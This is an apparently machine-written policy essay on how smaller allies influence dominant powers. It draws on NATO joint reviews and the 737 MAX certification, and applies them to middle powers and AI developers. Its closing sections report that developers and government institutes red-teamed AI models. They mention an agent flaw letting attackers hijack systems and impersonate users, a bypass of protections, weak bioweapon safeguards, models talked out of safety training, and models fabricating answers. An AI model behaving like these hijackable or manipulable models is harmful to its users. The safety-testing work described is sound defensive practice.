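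James, in *Influencing the United States*, updates Keohane's list fifty years later and groups the tactics into bargaining, lobbying and bonding. Lobbying can be direct, indirect or through a diaspora, and bonding can be political or institutional. He also points out that Keohane looked at influence from the American side. In his subtitle, James asks whether seeking influence is worth it for junior allies. The question is fair because an ally that sends troops to win favour in Washington has committed them even if it gains no influence.

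A list of tactics is not enough to predict when they will work. The counterfactual test is also hard to apply to them, since a US Navy that wanted to keep a base might have argued for the ally's policy without encouragement.

Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in *Cooperation Among Democracies* (1995) that shared norms explain more about relations between the United States and its European allies than bargaining strength does. In his account, democracies regard one another as members of a community, and their officials feel obliged to consult. They therefore hear their allies' views while they are still deciding what they want, so those views can shape their goals as well as the compromises they accept. Allies also give more influence to American officials who already agree with them.

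His cases include the Korean War, the Cuban missile crisis and the negotiations over a nuclear test ban between 1958 and 1963. He chose matters on which the United States had strong interests, because allies should have had almost no influence over them if material strength decided everything. In the test-ban case, British prime minister Harold Macmillan pressed both Eisenhower and Kennedy for an agreement. He had little to threaten them with, but some American officials also wanted a ban and could use his support against colleagues who did not. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban in August 1963.

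The missile crisis had frightened Washington and Moscow ten months earlier, so Kennedy might have wanted a treaty anyway. Researchers can test this only by tracing who persuaded whom, and even a good case study leaves some doubt. Case studies show how influence could have worked in more detail than a bargaining model can. They are less useful for judging how often it works, because the states in these cases were close allies long used to dealing with one another.

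Formal organisations can provide some of that practice. Thorhallsson and Steinsson note that small states prefer multilateral organisations partly because these lower the cost of diplomacy and constrain large states. Few such organisations exist for AI. A middle power whose officials meet a developer's safety staff every month can learn who shares its worries and what arguments they need. If it instead sends a letter before each release, the reply will probably come from the public affairs department.

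### Whether allies hold each other back

A safety choice often means holding back, so it helps to know whether allies can restrain each other. *To Concede or to Resist?* (Fang, Johnson and Leeds, 2014) studied this with a mathematical model and a statistical test. The model has three players: a challenger that makes a demand, a target that can concede or resist, and the target's ally. The paper argues that the ally affects both how much the challenger demands and how the target responds.

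Suppose, for example, that the target holds land worth 10 and the challenger demands 7 of it. Conceding would leave the target with 3. Fighting would cost it 3 and give it a 70% chance of keeping all its land if its ally helped, or a 30% chance if it fought alone.

| Target's choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Concede | 3 |
| Resist with the ally's help | 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 |
| Resist alone | 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 0 |

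The target would fight if its ally helped, but it does better by conceding if the ally refuses, so the refusal prevents a war. A promise of help would have led to war unless the challenger foresaw the promise and demanded less.

Fang, Johnson and Leeds conclude that allies are well placed to influence both sides, often in ways that lead to peace. This conclusion applies to allies in general, not specifically to weak ones. In the example, restraint works because the ally's help matters a great deal. If that help raised the chance of success only from 30% to 35%, fighting would be worth 0.5 and the target would concede regardless of what the ally did. A smaller party in AI can restrain a developer this way only if the developer needs something from it to go ahead.

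Statistical studies can cover many more disputes than a historian could trace and show whether states with certain kinds of alliance behave differently on average, but they have more difficulty showing why. *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises* describes two explanations for peace among states with alliances. Allies may restrain one another, or their alliance may deter outsiders from attacking. Either would lead to fewer wars, but only restraint involves one ally changing another's mind.

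### Go-betweens when great powers cannot check each other

The theories above assume that a smaller party wants something from one stronger party. AI has two leading states, and a country between them may gain influence because neither trusts the other. Tran (2026) makes this argument in *Brokerage in the Black Box* about "technological swing states", which have their own technical ability and ties to both the United States and China.

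The argument starts from the fact that even developers cannot fully explain why a large AI model produces a particular answer, a limit Tran expects to last. Governments therefore rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, much as drug regulators rely on clinical trials without always knowing how a drug works. This gives authority to whoever runs the checks. If the United States and China cannot verify each other's capabilities or promises, a capable third country that both find credible could do some of the checking, or translate between their rules.

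South Korea is an example of delay and hedging. It is an American ally, but it makes over 60% of the world's memory chips and sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories there. In 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers.

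Singapore cooperates with different powers on different subjects and is a hub for undersea cables and data centres. Its Model AI Governance Framework, introduced in 2019, combines rules from several places, and industry groups have adopted it as a template. In Tran's account, India influences how the debate is framed. At the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, it shifted discussion from security and precaution towards development and inclusion, and similar language appeared in later negotiations.

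These are real achievements for countries that do not lead in AI, but none quite fits the theory. South Korea won an exemption for its own companies, Singapore's framework spread among businesses, and India changed the wording of international texts. The United States and China did not accept a third country's certificate about each other's models in any of these cases, or change a safety choice because of one. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 also has no intermediary.

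The argument also involves two different kinds of ignorance. Nobody, including an auditor from Singapore, can fully explain how a model works. Checking whether a rival has secretly trained a model is a separate problem that requires access to data centres and records. Neutrality might help a country get that access, but each great power would still have to grant it. Tran says the paper does not offer a full causal theory and pays limited attention to companies, which control much of what an auditor would need to see.

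Evidence also comes from Intelligence Rising, a simulation game in which players take the parts of governments and AI companies as the technology advances. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games. They found that races between teams were destabilising and that company and national interests were hard to align. Players did reach international agreements, but repeatedly had trouble keeping them robust. This suggests that a weaker party may find it easier to get a stronger one to sign an agreement than to make it comply.

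Games of this sort can reveal moves that nobody had thought of and let people feel the pressure of a race before they face a real one. They cannot show how likely an outcome is, because the designers decide what a weak team can threaten or offer, and a player who gives way does not have to answer to shareholders.

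## Joint reviews of strategy: NATO in 1956, 1967 and 1979

In December 1967, the foreign ministers of NATO's fifteen members approved a short statement that gave the alliance two functions: to deter or repel an attack, and to seek a more stable relationship with the Soviet Union and its allies. Historians call the statement the Harmel Report, after Pierre Harmel, the Belgian foreign minister who had proposed a year-long study of the alliance's purpose. People often cite it as a case of small states influencing a superpower, but historians disagree about how much influence those states had.

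The study was a joint review of strategy, in which members of a coalition examine together what the coalition should do and write down their conclusions. In a consultation, by contrast, the dominant party hears its partners' views and then decides for itself, and in an audit, someone checks whether a party has followed existing rules.

Suppose a developer has a policy on when to release new AI models. In a joint review, officials from several governments would work with the developer to assess whether the policy was right, and would help write the next one. Asking a foreign government to comment on the policy would be a consultation, and hiring a firm to check whether staff followed it would be an audit.

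Joint reviewers can question a dominant party's aims, which an auditor usually cannot do, but the dominant party can still ignore what they write. NATO's members held several joint reviews of strategy during the Cold War, with mixed results. The United States was the dominant party in all of them, so Britain, France and West Germany count as smaller parties too, although each had far more weight than Belgium or Norway.

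### The Committee of Three

Under NATO's founding treaty of 1949, members consult when one of them believes its security is under threat. The treaty leaves open whether they must consult about anything else, and whether an ally may object to another's policy or only hear about it. *The divide* (Rynning, 2017) describes several attempts to settle this. In 1951 a committee of five members recommended frequent consultation, including on matters outside the North Atlantic area, and added that the more powerful members had special responsibilities. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, met 185 times between April 1952 and July 1954, but the allies still disagreed about how far these talks should constrain them.

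In May 1956 they asked three foreign ministers for advice: Lester Pearson of Canada, Gaetano Martino of Italy and Halvard Lange of Norway. While this Committee of Three was at work, Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. They had not consulted their allies, and American pressure soon made them stop. The committee reported that December and recommended five rules:

- Members should tell the Council about developments that significantly affect the alliance.
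- Any member may raise a matter of common interest in the Council.
- Members should consult before they adopt a policy that significantly affects the alliance or another member.
- They should take account of the views they hear, even when there is no consensus.
- When there is a consensus, each member should reflect it in its own policy or explain to the Council why it cannot.

The third rule covered what Britain and France had just done, but there was no penalty for breaking the rules. A government that rejected a consensus only had to explain why.

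The historian Lawrence Kaplan calls the report a *cri de coeur* of smaller nations that felt excluded from decisions. The Council endorsed it, but over the following decade members largely ignored its advice to consult early. Rynning adds that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed how much the allies' security still depended on Washington. By the counterfactual test, the committee had very little influence on American policy, but its report gave later reviewers some useful wording that every member had already accepted.

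### The crisis of 1966 and Belgium's proposal

On 7 March 1966, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, told President Johnson that France was withdrawing its forces from NATO's integrated command. NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. France remained a member, but from 1969 the treaty would allow any member to leave at a year's notice. NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, feared that France would leave.

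The alliance also had trouble explaining its purpose to the European public. Relations with the Soviet Union had improved since the crises over Cuba and Berlin, and many people wanted this relaxation, or *détente*, to go further. By 1967 most allied governments strongly opposed the American war in Vietnam. Kaplan thinks this was largely because they believed the war was diverting troops and money from Europe. Bozo's *Détente versus Alliance* (1998) therefore describes NATO's difficulty as fundamentally a crisis of legitimacy.

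Harmel proposed his study in November 1966. Canada had taken a similar initiative two years earlier, and *Reinventing NATO* presents Canada as a middle power that used the alliance to promote détente. Harmel's timing was better, and he took care to win over every member, including France. *The Harmel Study* (1967), a secret CIA memorandum written a week before the study ended, describes in detail what followed. In December the ministers resolved to study the alliance's future tasks. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, agreed on condition that the study did not lead towards political integration, and later regretted agreeing.

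Washington supported the idea from the start. Bagnato, in *NATO in the mid-1960s*, quotes a State Department telegram from that November, which listed the aims as finding the alliance an up-to-date role, keeping it relevant as East-West relations improved, and preserving public support for it. American officials also liked the fact that a study would show how far France stood from the other members. Brosio, whose diaries are Bagnato's main source, privately called the proposal "crackbrained". He thought that asking what NATO was for would suggest that its purpose was in doubt.

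### Four drafts

In February 1967 the Council created a Special Group, open to every member and chaired by Brosio. It set up four sub-groups, each with one or two rapporteurs who led the discussion and wrote the report. The rapporteurs were personally responsible for what they wrote, and their reports committed nobody else. They therefore did not have to negotiate every sentence, but some of the reports were very personal and other members would not accept them.

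Governments disagreed over the appointments. The Scandinavian members objected to a West German rapporteur on East-West relations, so Klaus Schütz of the West German foreign ministry had to share the job with Adam Watson of the British Foreign Office. Canada and Italy each declined to supply a rapporteur on problems outside the NATO area, which left that subject to the Dutch.

Schütz and Watson had to reconcile two camps. Norway, Denmark, Britain and Canada wanted NATO to develop steps towards a settlement with the Soviet Union. West Germany, with strong French support, wanted to deal with Eastern Europe on its own. Their draft accepted that both kinds of contact were necessary, called for urgent study of what a European settlement might look like, and proposed no new NATO body.

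Paul-Henri Spaak, a Belgian and former secretary general of NATO, reported on relations among the allies. He called for members to adopt a "common policy" on current issues, warned that Communism had given up none of its aims, and openly criticised France. The French objected vehemently, with support from Denmark and Canada, but Spaak refused to change his text. Denmark and Canada had reason to oppose a common policy, because it would have bound them too and they could expect the largest members to have most of the say in it.

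Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, wrote the third report, on defence. It caused the least argument, probably because the other fourteen members had already agreed on military matters after the French withdrawal. Kohler suggested exploring balanced cuts in both sides' forces and proposed a permanent NATO committee on arms control and disarmament. Only France opposed the committee, but Norway and Denmark joined France in mildly criticising Kohler for playing down the prospects for détente.

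C.L. Patijn, a Dutch professor of international relations, wrote about problems outside the NATO area and thought members should have common policies there too. At least five members joined France in objecting that he had gone too far. The United States was very interested in the subject, which made some Europeans wonder how much it still cared about Europe.

In September, before the drafts were complete, the American government listed its plans for all four reports in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1967). It wanted at least one major proposal from each sub-group, including Kohler's committee, a special group on European security, and a right for a few interested allies to meet under NATO's auspices about a crisis elsewhere. It wanted Spaak's sub-group to propose a "European caucus", in which the European members would discuss subjects among themselves before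 the full Council did. Washington did not want to push this idea itself in formal meetings, so it instructed American participants to encourage Belgium or another country to propose it.

If Belgium had made the proposal and the United States had then agreed, a small state would have appeared to persuade a superpower that had in fact asked for the proposal. Belgium would still have deserved some of the credit, since the idea of a caucus was originally Belgian. Kaplan gives a different account, in which American, British and German diplomats turned Harmel's initial interest in a European caucus into a broader programme for the whole alliance. The two accounts may be compatible, because the State Department wanted a caucus that would fit within wider Atlantic cooperation. In any case, the ministers did not adopt a proposal for a caucus.

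### How the text became shorter

The rapporteurs met for the last time on 11 and 12 October at Ditchley Park in England. Robert Bowie of the State Department and a Belgian official, von Bellinghen, condensed the four reports there into a 16-page summary, apparently to avoid the most contentious phrases in Spaak's and Patijn's reports. This is the clearest case of an American helping to soften the text. Patijn objected and rewrote two sections.

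France wanted to remove much more. Its representative at NATO, Roger Seydoux, rejected even the summary as "absolutely unacceptable", complaining that the principle of a common policy appeared on almost every page. Couve de Murville had warned Brosio in September that France would accept the challenge if the allies meant to provoke it. Harlan Cleveland, the American representative, replied on hearing this that nobody in the United States still regarded the French as allies and that it would not matter if they left.

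Most of the others thought it would matter. The West Germans did not want to risk losing an alliance that included France, and the Scandinavians valued France as a counterweight to West Germany. Britain was applying to join the Common Market and did not want to quarrel with Paris. According to NATO's own history of the exercise, *Harmel Report*, Brosio often had to mediate between the United States, which did not want France to force it into a decision, and members such as Britain that wanted a report France could accept.

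France and West Germany agreed a short statement in early November, but on the morning of the next Special Group meeting Seydoux withdrew from it on de Gaulle's instructions. Belgium had more success. Over the weekend of 18 to 20 November, Belgian and French officials informally agreed that the alliance should consult more and strengthen its solidarity without controlling national policy. The Special Group did not discuss their paper, but the CIA describes its wording as a "useful key" for the report's drafters. The Group then spent 12 hours on the text.

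The other fourteen members also had some leverage over France because they had an outside option. They hinted that if France kept obstructing the study, they could move much of the work to the Defence Planning Committee, where France no longer had a seat. By then many of them had also lost patience. Cleveland reported that "some of the usual wells of sympathy for French obstinacy had run dry".

The ministers made their last amendments and approved the report on 14 December. A comparison of NATO's *The Future Tasks of the Alliance* (1967), the adopted text, with the earlier proposals shows how much had gone:

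| Subject | Earlier proposal | What the ministers adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Relations among allies | Spaak: a "common policy" on current issues | Allies "are not obliged to subordinate their policies to collective decision" |
| European security | State Department: a special group under the Council | Allies "will examine and review suitable policies" |
| Arms control | Kohler: a permanent committee | Existing studies "will be intensified" |
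| Problems outside the NATO area | Patijn: "common policies" | Allies that wish to do so will consult "without commitment" |
| The two blocs in Europe | The fourteen: peace does not require dissolving "existing groupings" | Peace rests partly on using the alliance "constructively in the interest of détente" |

Even single words mattered. The Special Group's draft described the alliance as a "central clearing house" for exchanging views, but the adopted version omitted "central".

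France had therefore removed every new committee, every common policy and an obvious criticism of de Gaulle. The United States kept a little of what it had wanted, including more visits to NATO by officials from national capitals. Seydoux had told Brosio in November that NATO was not the right place for a policy of détente, but a month later France made an important concession by approving a public text that made détente one of NATO's two functions. In the text's best-known sentence, the ministers declared that military security and détente "are not contradictory but complementary".

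Brosio thought the text "insipid" and the outcome modest, though less disastrous than he had expected.

The reports by Spaak and Patijn, the two rapporteurs from small countries, lost the most content before the final version. Belgium influenced the text less through Spaak's draft than through Harmel's original proposal and the November deal with France. France, which had already left the military command and might leave the alliance, had the greatest effect on the wording of any smaller party.

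### Whether American policy changed

Kaplan gives the smaller allies the most credit. He describes the report as the voice of smaller nations urging that détente rank equally with defence, and says it reflected their influence over the United States in particular. Some evidence supports this. American policymakers did not think the Cold War had changed enough for détente to deserve equal status, yet their government signed a text that came close to giving it that. Lyman Lemnitzer, the American general who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, was uneasy about the allies' attitude even after 1967.

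But Kaplan also explains that Washington accepted a policy it only half believed in because the Vietnam War was causing it trouble at home, and it hoped the Europeans and the Soviet Union might help to end the war. If the war would have pushed Johnson towards détente anyway, the smaller allies deserve less credit for the policy.

The Harmel exercise also cannot have caused the original American decision to pursue détente, because that decision came first. On 7 October 1966, a month before Harmel made his proposal, Johnson called for faster progress in East-West relations in a speech in New York. His government was also negotiating with Moscow on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Brosio complained about this constantly in his diary, because he thought the Americans were preparing a deal with the Soviet Union behind the Europeans' backs.

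Other historians stress the role of the larger allies. Wenger (2004) argues in *Crisis and Opportunity* that talks between the United States, Britain and West Germany produced agreement on military strategy, force levels, cost sharing and nuclear consultation, which the other members then endorsed. In his account, the Harmel exercise instead restored NATO's political purpose and helped to turn détente from an understanding between two superpowers into a process that included the rest of Europe.

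Macintyre, in *Britain, Germany and the Harmel report*, writes that West Germany saw the exercise as an opportunity to strengthen its *Ostpolitik*, its policy of improving relations with Eastern Europe, and to ensure that its allies treated the division of Germany as an essential part of any settlement. Rynning puts more weight on West Germany's disagreement with France. He reads the report as placing defence first and making NATO indispensable to any change in Europe's security order, which makes it hard to conclude that the advocates of détente simply won.

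Later American actions should be better evidence than the text. Jamie Shea, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity for the Atlantic Council, lists three results: talks on reducing forces in Europe, the negotiations that led to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, and closer consultation with the allies about American arms control talks with the Soviet Union. He says Ostpolitik and President Nixon's own pursuit of détente were also major causes.

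The first result is weak evidence of the smaller allies' influence, because an American rapporteur had proposed balanced force reductions in his own report. (The talks lasted for years and never produced a treaty.) The closer consultation is stronger evidence, because the smaller allies had been asking for it since 1956, and a superpower bargaining with its main rival has few reasons of its own to invite comments from a dozen other governments.

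The archives might settle more of this, but the Special Group and its sub-groups met in private and issued no official minutes, according to NATO's archive guide to the *Harmel Report*. Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Turkey did send written comments to the sub-group on East-West relations, according to the file list in NATO's *Future Tasks of the Alliance*. Researchers can therefore trace who changed the text more easily than who influenced American officials' thinking. The CIA's analysts suspected that the greatest effect was on the governments' understanding of each other, since a year of heated argument had forced each to consider what the others cared about.

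On balance, the smaller allies seem to have had some influence over how the United States pursued détente, but very little over whether it did.

### The Nuclear Planning Group

While the Harmel exercise was under way, some of the same governments were starting a more specialised joint review. Most NATO members had no nuclear weapons and knew little about American plans for a nuclear war in Europe, though such a war would have destroyed their territory. The United States first offered a Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships that would carry nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, but that plan failed. Andrew Priest, in a volume edited by Wenger, Nuenlist and Locher, describes its replacement as a move "from hardware to software", in which the allies would share in the planning but would not get any of the weapons.

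The Nuclear Planning Group first met in April 1967. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, and other members took turns. France did not take part. Kaplan points out that its absence made it easier for smaller members to speak up, and that all the participating allies gained access to nuclear information they had not had before 1966.

The group's main early product was a set of guidelines, agreed in 1969, on how NATO might first use short-range nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war. Britain and West Germany did most of the drafting. This gave the Europeans a chance to raise questions that American planners might have passed over, such as whose territory the weapons would explode on.

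But no member of the group had a veto. The American president kept the final decision on using American weapons, and had promised to consult the allies only if time and circumstances allowed. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States put its forces around the world, including those in Europe, on a higher state of alert. It told most of its allies about this dangerous decision only afterwards, despite six years of regular meetings on nuclear planning.

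The group could still be useful, because guidelines can affect which weapons a government buys, where it puts them and what its officers practise, and these narrow a president's choices later. It is hard to tell how much the guidelines did so here, because the plans were secret and nobody ever had to carry them out. States that helped a developer write rules for handling a dangerous AI model would be in a similar position. They might well improve the rules, but the developer's managers would still be the ones applying them in an emergency.

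### The decision of December 1979

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. Western European governments, especially West Germany's, worried that the Americans might not risk their own cities to retaliate for an SS-20 attack on Europe. The obvious response was to put new American missiles in Europe, but these were likely to be very unpopular with people living nearby.

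NATO's members examined the problem in two groups, one on the missiles and one on arms control, both chaired by Americans. On 12 December 1979, their ministers decided that the United States would deploy 572 missiles in five European countries from 1983 and, in the meantime, offer to negotiate with the Soviet Union on limiting this type of weapon. This became known as the dual-track decision. Kaplan sees the Harmel Report's concern for détente behind the decision, since the allies again combined a military measure with a diplomatic one.

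The Netherlands, Denmark and Norway had pressed for a serious arms control offer because their governments faced strong opposition to the missiles at home. They don't deserve all the credit for it, because West Germany also wanted the offer, and the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and West Germany had discussed the combined approach at Guadeloupe in January without any of the smaller allies present. The case resembles the hypothetical one in which two states make the same request and either request might have been enough.

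This time the smaller allies had something valuable to withhold, which was their agreement to host missiles. Belgium and the Netherlands were two of the five planned host countries. West Germany had insisted that it would not be the only country on the European mainland to accept the missiles, so every other possible host had some bargaining power. Once Italy agreed, West Germany's condition was met and a Dutch refusal could no longer stop the plan. The Dutch government put off its decision on the 48 missiles assigned to it until 1985.

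The offer to negotiate helped persuade a reluctant public to accept the missiles, but it also committed the United States beyond the term of the government that made it. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 with many advisers who distrusted arms control, and European leaders told them that the missiles would be very hard to deploy without talks. The talks began that November. The smaller allies, together with West Germany, probably changed both what the American government did and when.

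The smaller allies' influence on the result is much less certain. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in late 1983, when the first missiles arrived, and the two sides reached a treaty only in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. The treaty abolished the whole class of missiles, including the 48 meant for the Netherlands, which had not yet arrived.

### Which conditions made a difference

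These cases share several features that might explain why some reviews worked better than others:

| | Committee of Three | Harmel exercise | Nuclear Planning Group | Dual-track decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to unity | Suez | French withdrawal, and the right to leave from 1969 | Allies' exclusion from nuclear decisions | Public opposition to the missiles |
| Mandate from ministers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
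| Main drafters | Canada, Italy, Norway | Large and small members together | Britain and West Germany | Groups under American chairmen |
| Published result | Yes | Yes, in short form | No | Yes |
| What Washington needed | Very little | Public support for the alliance | Allies content without their own nuclear weapons | Sites for the missiles |

Ministers mandated every review, including the Committee of Three's, so a mandate cannot explain the difference. The mandate was still useful in 1967 because Couve de Murville had agreed to the study in front of his colleagues. France could dispute the study's contents but could not easily argue against having one.

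A smaller party may have more influence if it drafts a text with the dominant party than if it writes the text alone. Three ministers from outside the great powers wrote the whole of the 1956 report, and the larger members ignored much of it. Kaplan regards the cooperation between large and small states in 1967 as a major change. People who help to write a text have some reason to defend it in their own government afterwards, and no American had helped to write the 1956 report.

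Publication has mixed effects. The 1956 report was public and had little effect, while the Nuclear Planning Group kept its guidelines secret and may have achieved more. Publishing helps most when voters care about the subject and can hold their government to its promise, as they did with the 1979 offer. But it also makes governments more careful about what they sign. In 1967 the rapporteurs could write frankly because their drafts committed nobody, and the language became much weaker once fifteen ministers had to put their names to it.

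The effect of a threat to unity is harder to judge. Suez was as serious a quarrel as the one in 1966, but it produced a report that changed very little. This may be because the 1956 crisis divided the largest members from each other, and no small ally was threatening to leave. By 1967 every member was approaching a date on which it would be free to leave, and the one that seemed most likely to do so won most of the arguments about wording. This fits the theory that a party's outside option gives it influence. It also means that a crisis can give the most influence to the member that least wants the review to succeed.

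The last row of the table matches the results best. Washington needed almost nothing new from Norway or Canada in 1956. In 1967 it needed its allies' voters to keep supporting the alliance, and it made modest concessions on consultation. In 1979 it needed land for its missiles, and it agreed to negotiate with its main enemy. The pattern rests on very few cases, and the need for missile sites would have given the allies leverage even without a review. The review added a set of officials who already knew each other's limits and a text in which to record the bargain.

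Middle powers that propose a joint review to a leading AI developer should therefore try to finish the review before giving the developer what it needs, such as permission to build a data centre or approval to sell to public hospitals. If they start afterwards, they will be closer to the position of the three ministers in 1956.

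## Joint reviews of safety evidence: aircraft and AI models

An AI developer can turn down a foreign government's proposed release policy by saying that it prefers its own, but it can't reasonably give that answer to someone who has just bypassed one of its safeguards.

In a joint review of safety evidence, smaller parties check whether a product or safeguard works as the dominant party claims, either by going through its tests or by running their own. NATO's reviewers in 1967 were arguing about what the alliance should do, so France could get a phrase removed simply because it disagreed. But disagreeing with a safety finding doesn't remove the fault, so the dominant party has to fix it, show that the reviewer is wrong, or carry on and risk an accident it was warned about.

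Reviewers of evidence gain influence by finding faults. How much they gain depends on who else learns of a fault and whether the reviewers can withhold an approval that the dominant party needs. AI reviewers rarely have this power, which is common among aviation regulators.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certifies that Boeing's aircraft are safe. Authorities in other countries then validate the FAA's certificates, which means they accept them after some checking of their own. They used to check fairly little, because the FAA knew Boeing's aircraft best and repeating its work would have been expensive. But each authority kept the right to ban an aircraft from its own airspace.

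Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a false reading set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

China and Indonesia grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took similar action on 12 March. That day Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, said its review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada closed its airspace to the MAX on 13 March, and the United States grounded it a few hours later.

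The other countries may have forced the FAA to act, since by then it was almost alone in letting the aircraft fly. But the FAA said it had acted on new evidence from the crash site and improved satellite tracking data, which suggested that the two flights had behaved similarly. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, had cited satellite data that morning. The FAA might therefore have grounded the aircraft that day even if no other country had done so.

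### What the joint review found

In April 2019, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review with NASA and nine foreign authorities, from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Christopher Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, chaired it. The reviewers examined how the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls, and published 12 recommendations in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in October 2019.

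The reviewers found that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, so the FAA did not know enough about it to assess it independently. The FAA had also left much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. The reviewers found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of these employees.

The reviewers had no vote on whether the 737 MAX could fly again, because the FAA had kept that decision separate from the review. They probably had more influence on later certification. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over company employees who do checks on its behalf. Several American investigations had reached similar conclusions by then, so the foreign reviewers deserve only part of the credit.

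### What foreign regulators obtained

EASA had more direct leverage outside the joint review. On 1 April 2019 it wrote to the FAA with its conditions for letting the aircraft back into European airspace. It would approve Boeing's design changes itself, carry out a wider design review of its own, wait until investigators understood the accidents well enough, and satisfy itself that pilots had adequate training. The main changes that followed had different origins:

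| Change | Where it came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once per event | Boeing, which began work after the first crash | Fitted before the aircraft returned |
| The two flight control computers check each other | FAA simulator tests in June 2019 | Fitted before the aircraft returned |
| Pilots train in a simulator | Canada called for this in April 2019, and Boeing recommended it in January 2020 | Required before pilots flew the aircraft again |
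| A third source of data on the angle of the nose | EASA | Boeing agreed to develop it and add it later |
| Pilots may silence a false stall warning | EASA and Canada | Allowed there in January 2021, but not by the FAA at the time |

The software and computer changes would almost certainly have happened without foreign demands. It is harder to tell whether Canada's request led to the simulator training, because Boeing changed its mind nine months later and had by then seen airline pilots struggle in its own tests.

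The last two changes are the clearest cases of foreign influence. EASA could insist on them because Boeing's European customers could not fly the aircraft without EASA's approval. It gave that approval on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, but compromised by letting the aircraft return before the third source of data was ready. Both changes eventually reached American passengers too, but only because Congress required them across the MAX fleet in December 2022, in return for giving Boeing more time to certify two new versions of the 737 MAX.

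China withheld approval for longer. Its regulator accepted the modified design in December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. This design was broadly the one other regulators had already approved, and China's trade dispute with the United States may explain some of the delay. China had at least as much power to withhold approval as EASA, but EASA had asked for something specific that Boeing's engineers could build.

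### Two AI developers test each other's models

American developers need no such approval to release a model at home or in most other countries. Outsiders usually review a model because the developer has invited them.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let each other test their publicly released models for safety, much as nuclear operators let competitors inspect their plants. Each company ran its own tests, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI called it the first joint evaluation of its kind. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, the companies gave each other special access to versions with fewer built-in safeguards because some safeguards would have interfered with the tests.

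Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models behaved as well as its own or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some "concerning behavior", especially when people tried to misuse them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* also reports that OpenAI found Anthropic's Claude models good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but less good at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety training. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's models attempted far more answers and made more things up.

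Both companies responded that their newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had improved. But they had released both models before publishing the results, so it is hard to credit the improvements to the exercise. The exercise also could not have delayed a release, because it covered only models already on the market.

Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. It said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, while OpenAI said it had followed normal industry practice. Anthropic made an exception for safety evaluation, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. The exception was sensible, but it meant OpenAI could keep testing Anthropic's models only as long as Anthropic allowed it.

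The two companies were roughly equal, and each could let the other examine a leading model. Mistral and Cohere have weaker models to share, so they might have to offer specialist skill instead.

### What government institutes found

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ specialists who test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntary agreements with both. Before OpenAI launched o3 in 2025, it gave outside testers early versions and the final release candidates. The testers included both organizations and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

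OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American institute had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a person's behalf, and later tested the released version. The institute found two faults that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Its specialists first thought the faults were harmless because OpenAI had other protections, but they later found a way past those protections that worked about half the time.

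OpenAI said it fixed both faults within one business day of hearing about them. Such a quick fix to the reported faults is good evidence of influence under the counterfactual test. Someone else might have found them eventually, but that person could have been an attacker.

The British institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. OpenAI gave it non-public information about the safeguards, and versions of the models without some of them. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, better enforcement of its rules and new training for the filters that screen users' requests. Anthropic gave a similar account of its work with both institutes that month, and said that one finding had led it to rebuild part of its safeguards instead of only repairing the weak spot.

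Britain influenced both companies' release decisions, despite having no legal power over them, because it had built a team that could find faults the companies had missed and had earned enough trust to see things most outsiders could not. Other middle powers could do the same, though they would have to compete with the developers for staff.

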